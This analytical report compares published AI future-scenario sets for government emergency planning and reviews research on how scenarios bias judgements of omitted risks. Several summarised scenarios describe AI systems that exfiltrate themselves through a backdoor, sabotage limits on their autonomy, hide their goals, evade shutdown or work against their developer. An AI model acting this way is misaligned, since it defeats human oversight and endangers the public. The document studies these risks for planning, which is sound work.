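Two of the sets sort futures mainly by how fast AI improves. The five scenarios that GO-Science published in June 2026 describe the world in 2030. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. The OECD's set has four trajectories to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes these four and adds two variations on each.

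CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, which its staff chose from 512 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also have five scenarios. In AI Stall, AI barely improves but becomes more reliable and spreads everywhere. In Precarious Precipice, it stops just short of human level. The other three involve superintelligence. In Hypercompetition, rivals have several controllable superintelligent systems. In Hyperpower, there is a single controllable one, and in Rogue ASI, there is one that nobody can control.

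*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead sets out four scenarios for how governments could respond to AI. Countries could jointly build and then use the means to halt dangerous AI work, the US could race ahead with a national project, governments could carry on with light regulation, or they could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story that splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

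In the table, "happens" means that the event occurs in the story, at any scale, and "risk" means that the writers only mention it as a possibility.

| Catastrophe | GO-Science | Hobbs and colleagues | CFG | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Barnett and Scher | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Happens: Take-Off, Open Frontier | Absent | Happens: Diplomacy, Loss of Control | Happens: Rogue ASI | Risk | Happens: race ending |
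| Biological attack | Risk: Take-Off, Open Frontier | Absent | Risk: Diplomacy | Happens: AI Stall | Risk | Risk |
| Cyberattack | Happens: Open Frontier | Absent | Happens: Decentralised Mayhem | Happens: AI Stall | Risk | Risk, amid hacking between states |
| Concentration of power | Happens: Take-Off, Transformation Economy | Absent | Happens: Silicon Blackmail | Happens: Hyperpower | Risk | Happens: slowdown ending |
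| War between great powers | Risk: Take-Off | Absent | Happens: Hot War | Risk: Hypercompetition | Risk | Risk |
| Gradual loss of influence | Happens: Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Absent | Risk: Big AI | Risk: Precarious Precipice | Not one of their four main risks | Happens: race ending |

Apart from the OECD's, the sets mention almost every type of catastrophe on the list, but planners need more detail than a mention. To test its vaccine stockpile against a biological attack, the security department needs to know roughly how many people fall ill, how fast, and what else has stopped working.

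Biological attack is the weakest row by this standard. None of the five UK stories includes one. Open Frontier and Take-Off mention AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities", which malicious people could exploit, but only the glossary explains that these include help with biological weapons. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's AI Stall, AI helps bioterrorists cause serious harm, but this takes up one sentence and no particular attack is described. In CFG's Diplomacy, a company's filters catch 95% of attempts to jailbreak its model, or trick it into bypassing its safeguards, but the company warns that a single success could let terrorists make a bioweapon. The warning persuades the US and China to stop companies from releasing more capable models, so the story covers how to prevent an attack but not how to respond to one.

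Barnett and Scher have a "risk" in nearly every row because they define their scenarios by what governments do, and a scenario defined that way can still end in several ways. Their four main risks are loss of control, misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule. They think every path except the coordinated halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their scenarios are useful for choosing between policies, but a department that wants to rehearse an emergency would have to write its own emergency scenario.

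### How bad it gets before the story stops

The sets that include loss of control differ greatly in how severe it is. In Diplomacy, a user tells an AI agent called Nova to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor that an earlier copy of it had left in the company's systems while helping to secure them. It uses the backdoor to copy itself to rented servers abroad, where the copies run scams and steal about $140,000 before the company and the US military shut them down. The episode frightens governments into cooperating, but few people are hurt.

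Rogue ASI is at the other extreme. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that once a rogue system can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. As a last resort, they suggest measures including isolating or destroying its data centre and shutting down the internet. Almost every plan would fail in this scenario, so it mainly shows that prevention matters.

GO-Science's Take-Off stops between the two. The leading AI system has picked up hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems, sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and hides all this well enough that each incident looks isolated. By 2030 it has done nothing catastrophic. Possible attacks on infrastructure and the threat to human existence appear only in a short outlook to 2040. Take-Off can therefore test whether a government would notice the problem, but it doesn't cover the week after the system acts.

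Emergency planners would probably get the most from a middle case, in which an AI system does great damage but people can still respond. Open Frontier comes closest to this. Its rogue systems coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. AI progress has slowed in this scenario, so it also usefully illustrates how AI could get out of control without being superintelligent.

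### Speed of progress and kinds of harm

Hobbs and colleagues describe each trajectory by its scores on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means roughly human level. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of the nine by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve robots. The variations change a few scores. In Forgetful AI, for example, systems are creative and monitor their own work well but can't durably learn anything new. None of the 12 descriptions includes people using AI to hurt others or AI hurting people on its own.

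A planner who knows only how capable AI is can't tell which of these harms to expect. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score in the UK set, but in Slow Burn defenders mostly keep up with attackers and little goes badly wrong, while in Open Frontier hostile groups keep disrupting critical infrastructure. The main difference is that in Open Frontier anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best and strip out its safeguards.

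Cass-Beggs and da Mota covered more kinds of harm from a similar starting point by adding two variables. They combined five speeds of progress, two levels of control (people can reliably control AI, or they can't) and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one), for 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. At the highest speed, control and the number of developers determine whether the main danger is war, tyranny or a rogue superintelligence. A set based on speed alone would have put all three dangers in one scenario.

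They also chose scenarios differently, preferring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. They argued that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would be too serious to ignore. They considered reliable human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but included it in two of their five scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. An ordinary plausibility test might have removed both, along with the set's main examples of tyranny and of war between superpowers.

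Their selection also lacks a full scenario like Open Frontier, in which fairly ordinary AI systems escape control, though Precarious Precipice mentions that AI agents could do so. For AI below human level, they chose only scenarios in which people can mostly control it, reasoning that weaker systems are easier to control and that people use reliable systems more. The UK experts similarly linked safety and use in 2023.

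The broader sets say little about harm, for good reasons. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs and colleagues, was meant to give governments a baseline for AI's abilities, from which others could work out the consequences. It states that its scenarios are not "collectively exhaustive". This division of labour is sensible as long as someone does work out the consequences. According to the OECD's page on the paper, it contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

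GO-Science wanted one set that every department could use, from education to defence, so it avoided detailed assumptions about any sector and encouraged departments to write their own versions. It admits that some important issues may not appear in any of the five scenarios. Departments will naturally add harms within their own area, such as pandemics for a health ministry or financial crashes for a finance ministry, but loss of control may not seem to fall within any department's area.

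Sets based on speed also date quickly. In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, the best AI in 2030 can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about four hours. Hobbs and colleagues published this in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. GO-Science reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the figure had already reached about 12 hours by that same February.

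### What changed in the UK set

GO-Science revised its 2023 scenarios because AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown sharply, and relations between the major powers had changed. It kept the method and most of the factors. Reviewers had objected that one factor combined how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces, so GO-Science split it in two. It also renamed the safety factor "security" and the access factor "distribution and model access".

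| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Distribution and access | Cooperation | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
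| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so they don't mean the same as in 2023. A capability score of 1 now means AI substantially better than 2026's, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use. This is why Open Frontier can be more dangerous than readers might expect from its low capability score.

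Augmented Growth is the only new scenario. GO-Science added it to balance risks with opportunities, and it gives the set the cooperative world that the 2023 version lacked. To make room, GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge scenario and called the result Take-Off. Both old scenarios involved AI that pursues the wrong goals, but Knife's Edge had a safety score of 4, which made its world look fairly safe. GO-Science cut the score to 1 for Take-Off, partly to include the themes of Unpredictable Advanced AI and partly because a low score matched the story better.

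Take-Off fills the gap in the 2023 set because its AI is highly capable, unsafe and heavily used. The 2023 experts expected people to avoid unsafe AI, but in Take-Off people use it because the system hides its faults and because companies and governments fear losing a race if they wait.

The revision also moved self-improving AI from the wildcards to the main scenarios, so teams that skip the wildcards will now consider it. In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the resulting systems outperform experts at virtually every mental task.

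But the merger created a new gap. Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the most capable AI with the widest access. In the 2026 set, the three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more all score 3 or less for distribution. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, allies get limited access months later, and notable developers no longer publish their models' weights. The set no longer includes a world where the best systems are far better than today's and almost anyone can run one of them. A small group would have the most powerful help with a pathogen in such a world.

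Two GO-Science scenarios cover part of this, though it is not the main subject of either. In Transformation Economy, openly available models are about 18 months behind the best ones but still give attackers significant help. Take-Off mentions the danger of terrorists getting hold of the technology.

### One scenario for most of the danger

Most of the set's worst possibilities appear in a single scenario, Take-Off, which includes a misaligned AI system, an arms race as tense as the Cold War, and extreme power in the hands of one American partnership. An official who thinks Take-Off's AI is too advanced for 2030 can dismiss the scenario, and the other four contain no comparable threat.

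A department that uses only some of the scenarios can also miss a kind of harm. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice suits its purpose, which was to learn how the health system would use advanced AI, but it leaves out Open Frontier, in which cyberattacks regularly disrupt critical infrastructure. Hospitals are part of that infrastructure, and they would also treat the victims if someone used an open model to start an epidemic.

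Combining the dangers also makes it harder to learn from a failed test. Suppose the security department plans to rely on American help in an AI emergency, and the plan fails in Take-Off. It could have failed because the AI system deceived the Americans, because they were busy with China, or because they no longer shared what they knew. These problems need different solutions. The department could find out which one mattered by changing one feature of the scenario at a time, for example by keeping the arms race but making the AI obedient.

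Including only one severe scenario is defensible in a set that also has to help people plan teacher training and job centres, since three catastrophes out of five would be of limited use to them. But a department responsible for national security needs at least one scenario in which powerful AI obeys the wrong people and another in which it obeys nobody, because a safeguard against one may not help with the other. For example, secure control of an AI system protects the public from the system but not from whoever controls it.

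The UK set has little on great-power war beyond warnings. Conflict in East Asia interrupts the chip supply in Open Frontier, and faulty automated decisions could start a war in Take-Off, but no scenario describes how a war between the US and China would unfold. Of the sets in the table, only CFG's includes such a war as an ending. A government that wants to know how it would get chips, medicines or cloud computing during such a war would have to extend the UK scenarios itself.

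### Losing influence without a disaster

Gradual loss of human influence is hard to capture in a scenario because it may never produce a dramatic event. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how it could happen even if every AI system does what its user wants. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions can undercut one that keeps people in charge, so competitors follow. Governments and armies face the same pressure. Eventually people may matter so little as workers or decision makers that it becomes hard for them to insist on anything.

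In Precarious Precipice, a country that adopts AI too slowly becomes poorer and militarily weaker, while one that adopts it too fast becomes dependent on systems its people no longer direct. Even a government that knew the right level of adoption might not be able to stay there unless its rivals agreed to similar limits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest international limits on how far AI takes over decisions in certain areas.

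GO-Science's scenarios handle this class better than most other sets do. In Transformation Economy, managers still approve major decisions but overrule AI less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the misaligned system more freedom. By contrast, the systems in Transformation Economy are generally safe, so a test for hidden goals would find nothing wrong even as people lost influence.

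Most of the damage is not visible in a scenario that ends in 2030. A department that looks only at the end state will see high productivity, better healthcare and managers who still sign the papers. GO-Science's outlook to 2040 warns that people will probably lose more power as they delegate further decisions, even if AI remains secure. To test a plan against this loss of power, officials would need a later end date or interim measures, such as how often managers reject AI's advice and whether anyone could still do the work without it.

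### *AI 2027* and the record so far

*AI 2027* is the most specific of the six sets, so it is the easiest to compare with events. In its story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its AI systems during 2027. One of these systems, Agent-4, turns out to be working against the company. With a Chinese rival close behind, a small committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and by 2030 AI has taken over and killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and has safer systems built, which leaves a handful of officials and executives in charge of superintelligence.

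The AI Futures Project, which produced the story, graded the story's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed very roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, a year of the story would take about a year and a half. It found most of the qualitative predictions on pace.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) had already criticized the forecasting model behind the scenario's dates. One criticism concerned an assumption, which the model included as a serious possibility, that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles faster and faster. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. AI would then be able to do tasks of any length in less than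 six years from the start. titotal argued that this curve had little justification and fitted past data poorly. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar assumption for the trajectory in which progress accelerates, but they present it as one of four possibilities.

Later figures fit the story's pace better. According to the METR estimates that GO-Science cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. Hobbs and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months for this kind of task. The faster growth doesn't prove that the curve titotal criticised has the right shape, but it is evidence against assuming a steady seven-month doubling time.

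None of this helps much in judging which catastrophes the set should include. The story splits into two endings in late 2027, so grading its predictions for 2025 can't show which ending is more likely, and both would be just as bad if they came two years later. *AI 2027* could also get the pace right and still miss the catastrophe that happens. Its endings cover loss of control and concentration of power, but its early chapters could lead almost as plausibly to a war over Taiwan or an epidemic started by people using an open model.

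## How scenarios change people's judgement of what was left out

A gap in a scenario set would do less harm if readers kept it in mind. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people notice what has been left out, mostly with topics such as floods, heart attacks and cars that won't start. These experiments suggest that people who read four AI scenarios will probably overestimate how likely those four are and think too little about the outcomes left out.

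### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

A flood caused by an earthquake is only one kind of flood, so it can't be more probable than a flood from any cause. Yet people often judge it to be more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

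In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate more than tripled. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction.

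Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure pulls up their estimate of the chance that both occur. When they asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, which removed the link between the events, only 29% of another group made the same mistake.

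Kahneman and Tversky also described a "simulation heuristic", in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. Wright and Goodwin see this as a problem for scenario planning, because imagining a chain of events makes it seem more likely than the probabilities of the separate events justify. The arrows and stories used in intuitive logics, a scenario-planning method, are meant to make a future easy to imagine. If participants built the chain from ideas they already held, the exercise may also make them more confident in those ideas.

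An AI scenario might describe an arms race that leads companies to skip safety tests, after which a system escapes. A reader may therefore think this sequence is more likely than loss of control in general. But the experiment in Istanbul doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. The forecasters who saw the shorter question may not have thought of any way relations could break down, so their 0.14% may have been too low. A story about an engineered pandemic could likewise correct an estimate that was too low, though only for the route to disaster it describes.

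Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. If Sotala is right that AI could lead to disaster by many separate routes, its dangers are mostly of the second kind, and people who think in scenarios will tend to underestimate them.

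Simple changes to the question reduce this error. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking students beforehand what percentage of the men were over 55 reduced the error rate to 31%. Asking for numbers out of 100 men reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. The security department could similarly ask its staff to picture 100 possible futures and say in how many an AI system escapes control, in how many there is an arms race, and in how many both happen.

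Such help is useful because people struggle to judge the probability of combined events even when no story misleads them. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked respondents for the probability that three independent events would all occur. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept their answers within this limit.

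### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. Students looked at a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. The failure was a car not starting, and the students estimated how many out of every 100 such failures each branch caused. The last branch was "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

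One group saw a tree with six named branches. Two other groups saw trees with three of those branches removed. Someone who noticed the omissions would have added the missing branches' weight to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
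| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" if it had absorbed the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the first pruned tree, "all other problems" should have gained 39 points but gained only about 6, or 16% of the expected increase. With the second, it gained 28% of the expected increase. The students gave nearly all the remaining points to the branches they could still see. The expected increases are based on the judgement of the students who saw the full tree. Those students may have been wrong about cars, but the three groups should still have agreed with one another.

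The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Sixteen of them saw the first pruned tree and gave "all other problems" 21.5 points, but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have received 44.1. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the experts were almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing weight to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. These groups are small, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

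In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is more worrying for AI scenarios than the first result. If a set leaves out biological attacks, readers may misjudge how the danger divides among the remaining threats and also underestimate the total danger.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure whether a cause belongs under "other" or under a named branch, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The study found that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about categories can make the problem worse.

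Trust could still matter a lot with AI scenarios. A reader who knows that dozens of experts worked on a government's set can reasonably expect it to contain the main dangers. Suppose that 40% of the danger lies outside the set. Readers who adjusted as little as the students with the first tree would move 6 of those 40 percentage points to "other", and readers who adjusted as much as the mechanics would move 16. Most published AI sets have no "other" category where readers could record this adjustment.

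### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Scenario planners reasonably reply that people are far too sure of themselves without scenarios. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, rather than 2%. In one study, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be for the clay under it to fail, each giving a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of this would have been under 1%.

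Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, argues that scenarios can use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it should, which offsets people's habit of expecting the future to stay close to their best guess. In Schoemaker's experiments, people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios.

Wright and Goodwin cite Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting* (1996) for the warning that building scenarios may make people overconfident in their ability to anticipate the future. This can happen even when people give wider ranges than before. Before a workshop, an official might expect AI to make research two to five times faster by 2035. Afterwards, the official might say one to 20 times, but also feel sure that one of the four stories the group discussed will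 turn out to be roughly right. The wider range is probably an improvement, but the new confidence could stop the official from looking for a fifth story.

Having several scenarios guards against overconfidence in any one of them, but people can still be overconfident in the set as a whole. A wider range does not necessarily contain what later happens, and the 2025 experiment on "surprising" extremes also did not test whether it does.

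For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and to break the broad possibilities into more specific scenarios. As the experts imagined each scenario in detail, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their willingness to entertain many possibilities made them more prone to this error.

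Suppose an official reads four AI scenarios that can't occur together and gives each a 35% chance. These add up to 140%, so the official corrects the mistake by scaling each one down to 25%. The four scenarios now take up the full 100%, which leaves nothing for any other future. If the official had also given "other" 10%, scaling down would have left it with under 7%. Correcting the total can therefore make the omission harder to notice, because the probabilities no longer look wrong.

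### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science and CFG both publish their AI scenarios without probabilities. CFG considered adding them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility, and the decisions that could lead to it, without being told which was more likely.

One argument for this choice is that probabilities would look more exact than they are. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress, where one analysis found that predictions from the website Metaculus barely beat chance. It would also be unclear whether a probability applied to the exact story or to a whole range of similar futures.

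Another argument is that readers would anchor on the numbers. A busy minister who is told that one scenario has a 60% chance and another 3% may read only the first. Shackle's objection also applies again to unknown outcomes, since a group can't easily say how much of the 100% to reserve for a kind of catastrophe it has never thought of.

The main argument against leaving out probabilities is that readers will supply them anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care set aside two of the five UK scenarios, it effectively gave them no weight in that exercise. Other readers may unthinkingly assume that each of the five has a 20% chance, which leaves no probability for any other outcome. Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) made this case about climate policy in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use*. They argue that detailed storylines lead people to overrate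 the futures described and overlook others, and that users still have to judge probabilities when none are given.

Planners who avoid probabilities still rely on judgements of likelihood when they choose what to include. GO-Science did this with its wildcards, and CFG did it with some of the combinations it discarded. Readers can't see how strong these judgements were.

Readers also cannot safely judge how likely a scenario is from how extreme it looks. CFG estimated AI's future scores on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 stands for a strong reference solution. In Take-off, its fastest scenario, the estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as the median forecast on Metaculus. This comparison covers only one measure and one year.

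Probabilities are hardest to avoid when a policy helps in only some scenarios. Convergence Analysis, which promotes scenario planning, concedes that planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose a vaccine stockpile costs 1 unit and would prevent 40 units of harm in one of four scenarios, a pandemic. The stockpile is worth buying if the futures that scenario represents have a total probability above 1/40, or 2.5%. Someone who treats the four scenarios as equally likely will expect a benefit of 10 units, while someone who gives the pandemic a 1% chance will expect 0.4. They need to decide only whether the probability is above or below 2.5%, not agree on an exact figure.

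*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramirez and Selin, 2014) relates the disagreement to different ideas of what scenarios are for. This is a useful way to settle it in practice. A workshop meant to loosen people's assumptions does not need probabilities and may go better without them. A government that uses the same scenarios to divide a budget needs at least a rough probability range for each clearly described set of futures, and another for everything else. It would be wise to ask for these estimates both before and after people read the scenarios, to see how much the stories alone change them.

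### What AI researchers put under "other"

One survey asked AI safety and governance researchers to divide probability among several catastrophes and a line for everything else. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 replied. The respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The five named scenarios were:

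- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
- many AI systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence bring about a sudden collapse of human control
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

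The median share of the danger that researchers assigned to each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The survey had included these five because they were the most prominent in earlier discussion, yet "other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and a mean of 25%. Some researchers described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time.

The fault-tree experiments suggest that even the AI researchers' median of 20% for "other scenarios" may have been too low. The mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what their colleagues' answers implied. If the researchers made an error of the same size, the right median would have been around 40%. Nobody has tested whether they did, and people who study AI risk may be better than most at remembering what a list omits. The 20% is a share of the total risk, so if an existential catastrophe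 from AI had a 5% chance, "other scenarios" would account for one percentage point.

The medians were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlapped, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged in reply to comments that their definition of catastrophe was unclear in borderline cases. They advised readers to treat the results as signposts.

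The survey records what a small field believed six years ago. Apart from the single hostile system, almost all the scenarios had then been prominent for only about four years. Writers have since worked out others in detail, so a survey today would need a longer list and might leave less under "other". *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, aims to collect the published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and to look for gaps. It would be a good basis for a new survey, although it would miss any scenario that nobody has written down.

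Newer surveys have mostly asked about other things. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. On average they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened, and 28% to say the slow one was. Because every possible future has to be matched to one of the three, the answers can't show how much the experts think the scenarios leave out.

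In the largest surveys, respondents estimate how likely extreme outcomes are overall. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not published the 2024 results by October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The median probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%, as AlexChalk notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

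The estimates varied even more in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament for experts and skilled forecasters. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. A threshold like the 2.5% for the vaccine stockpile falls well inside that range, so these experts could read the same scenario, agree about its harm, and still disagree about whether to spend the money.

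The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. When the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance in the form "one in X", the median was one in 15 million. Grace and colleagues also found that wording had large effects, and Convergence Analysis quotes their warning that the respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". A planner who adds probabilities to a scenario set should therefore publish the exact question and the full spread of answers along with the average.

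## Building scenarios backward from a catastrophe

To include catastrophes that a scenario set would otherwise miss, Wright and Goodwin propose starting from the harm and reasoning back to its causes. They think reasoning forward can miss extreme outcomes because a group can follow only a few of the countless possible chains of events, and because nothing directs it to the ones that would most damage its own objectives. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios already in the set doesn't add the missing ones.

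### Pushing the worst case further

The group first lists its organisation's main objectives and estimates the best and worst levels it could reach on each. A level can be a figure, such as annual profit, or a description, such as the state of a company's reputation. The group then lists the drivers of each objective, the factors that determine how well the organisation does on it.

Suppose one of the security department's objectives is to keep the electricity on. Its members think the worst AI could do by 2035 is black out one city for a day. The drivers they list are how much of the grid AI runs, how well engineers can run the grid by hand, and who might want to attack it. The facilitator then suggests something worse, such as a week without power across a region, and asks whether these drivers, or others the group has missed, could combine to cause it. If someone can explain how, the facilitator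 suggests a month without power across the country. The group stops when it finds the next level implausible, and must then write down why. Finally, it works back from the full range of outcomes to the drivers, or combinations of drivers, that account for most of it.

Wright and Goodwin illustrate this with a London taxi firm that gets more customers when underground trains are slow. The owners can't see how a 30-minute train journey could take less than 20 minutes within a few years, so they treat 20 minutes as the lower limit. But they can easily see journeys becoming much longer, for example if staff began searching passengers' bags after a terrorist attack. Thinking about extreme train times therefore leads them to consider terrorism.

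The method still uses plausibility as its test, so people may reject unfamiliar outcomes. Their first guess may also influence where they stop. A group that starts from a one-day blackout may feel bold when it reaches a week, and go no further. However, the group now has to give reasons for excluding an outcome, and other people can check those reasons. If the department writes that a month-long blackout is impossible because engineers can restart the grid by hand, an outsider can ask when the engineers last practised this.

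To turn the drivers into a story, Wright and Goodwin suggest working out how each party would react, given its interests. They cite a study by Green, in which university students played the parties in six conflicts and predicted the outcomes accurately. In the department's workshop, members could play the grid operator, its AI supplier, a rival supplier and the energy minister.

### Event trees, fault trees and imagined hindsight

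Engineers reason both forward and backward. An event tree starts from an incident, such as a fault in an AI system that helps run the power grid. It branches forward at each question about what happens next, such as whether the engineers notice the fault, whether they can take over by hand, and whether the fault spreads to other regions. Each yes-or-no question can double the number of endings, many of them harmless.

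A fault tree starts from the disaster, which engineers call the top event, and branches back to its causes. At each branching, the analyst marks whether the disaster requires all of the causes (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate). Working backward keeps the analyst focused on chains of events that end in the disaster, but a fault tree for a blackout leaves out any other harm that the same AI fault could cause. An event tree that starts from a fault leaves out deliberate attacks. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1984 paper by Paté-Cornell for the finding that using both kinds of tree improves reliability analysis.

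A fault tree is only as good as its list of causes, and the 1978 experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed that people are bad at noticing missing ones. Wright and Goodwin suggest a remedy from a study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). The facilitator asks people to assume that the event has already happened and to explain what caused it. According to Wright and Goodwin, people in the study thought of more causes when they looked back than when they looked ahead.

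Asking people to imagine that the blackout has already happened makes it both past and certain. If the certainty is what helps, telling them that the blackout will definitely happen in 2035 might work just as well. The group also still has to check the causes it lists, since having more of them doesn't necessarily mean they are better.

### Four routes to the same blackout

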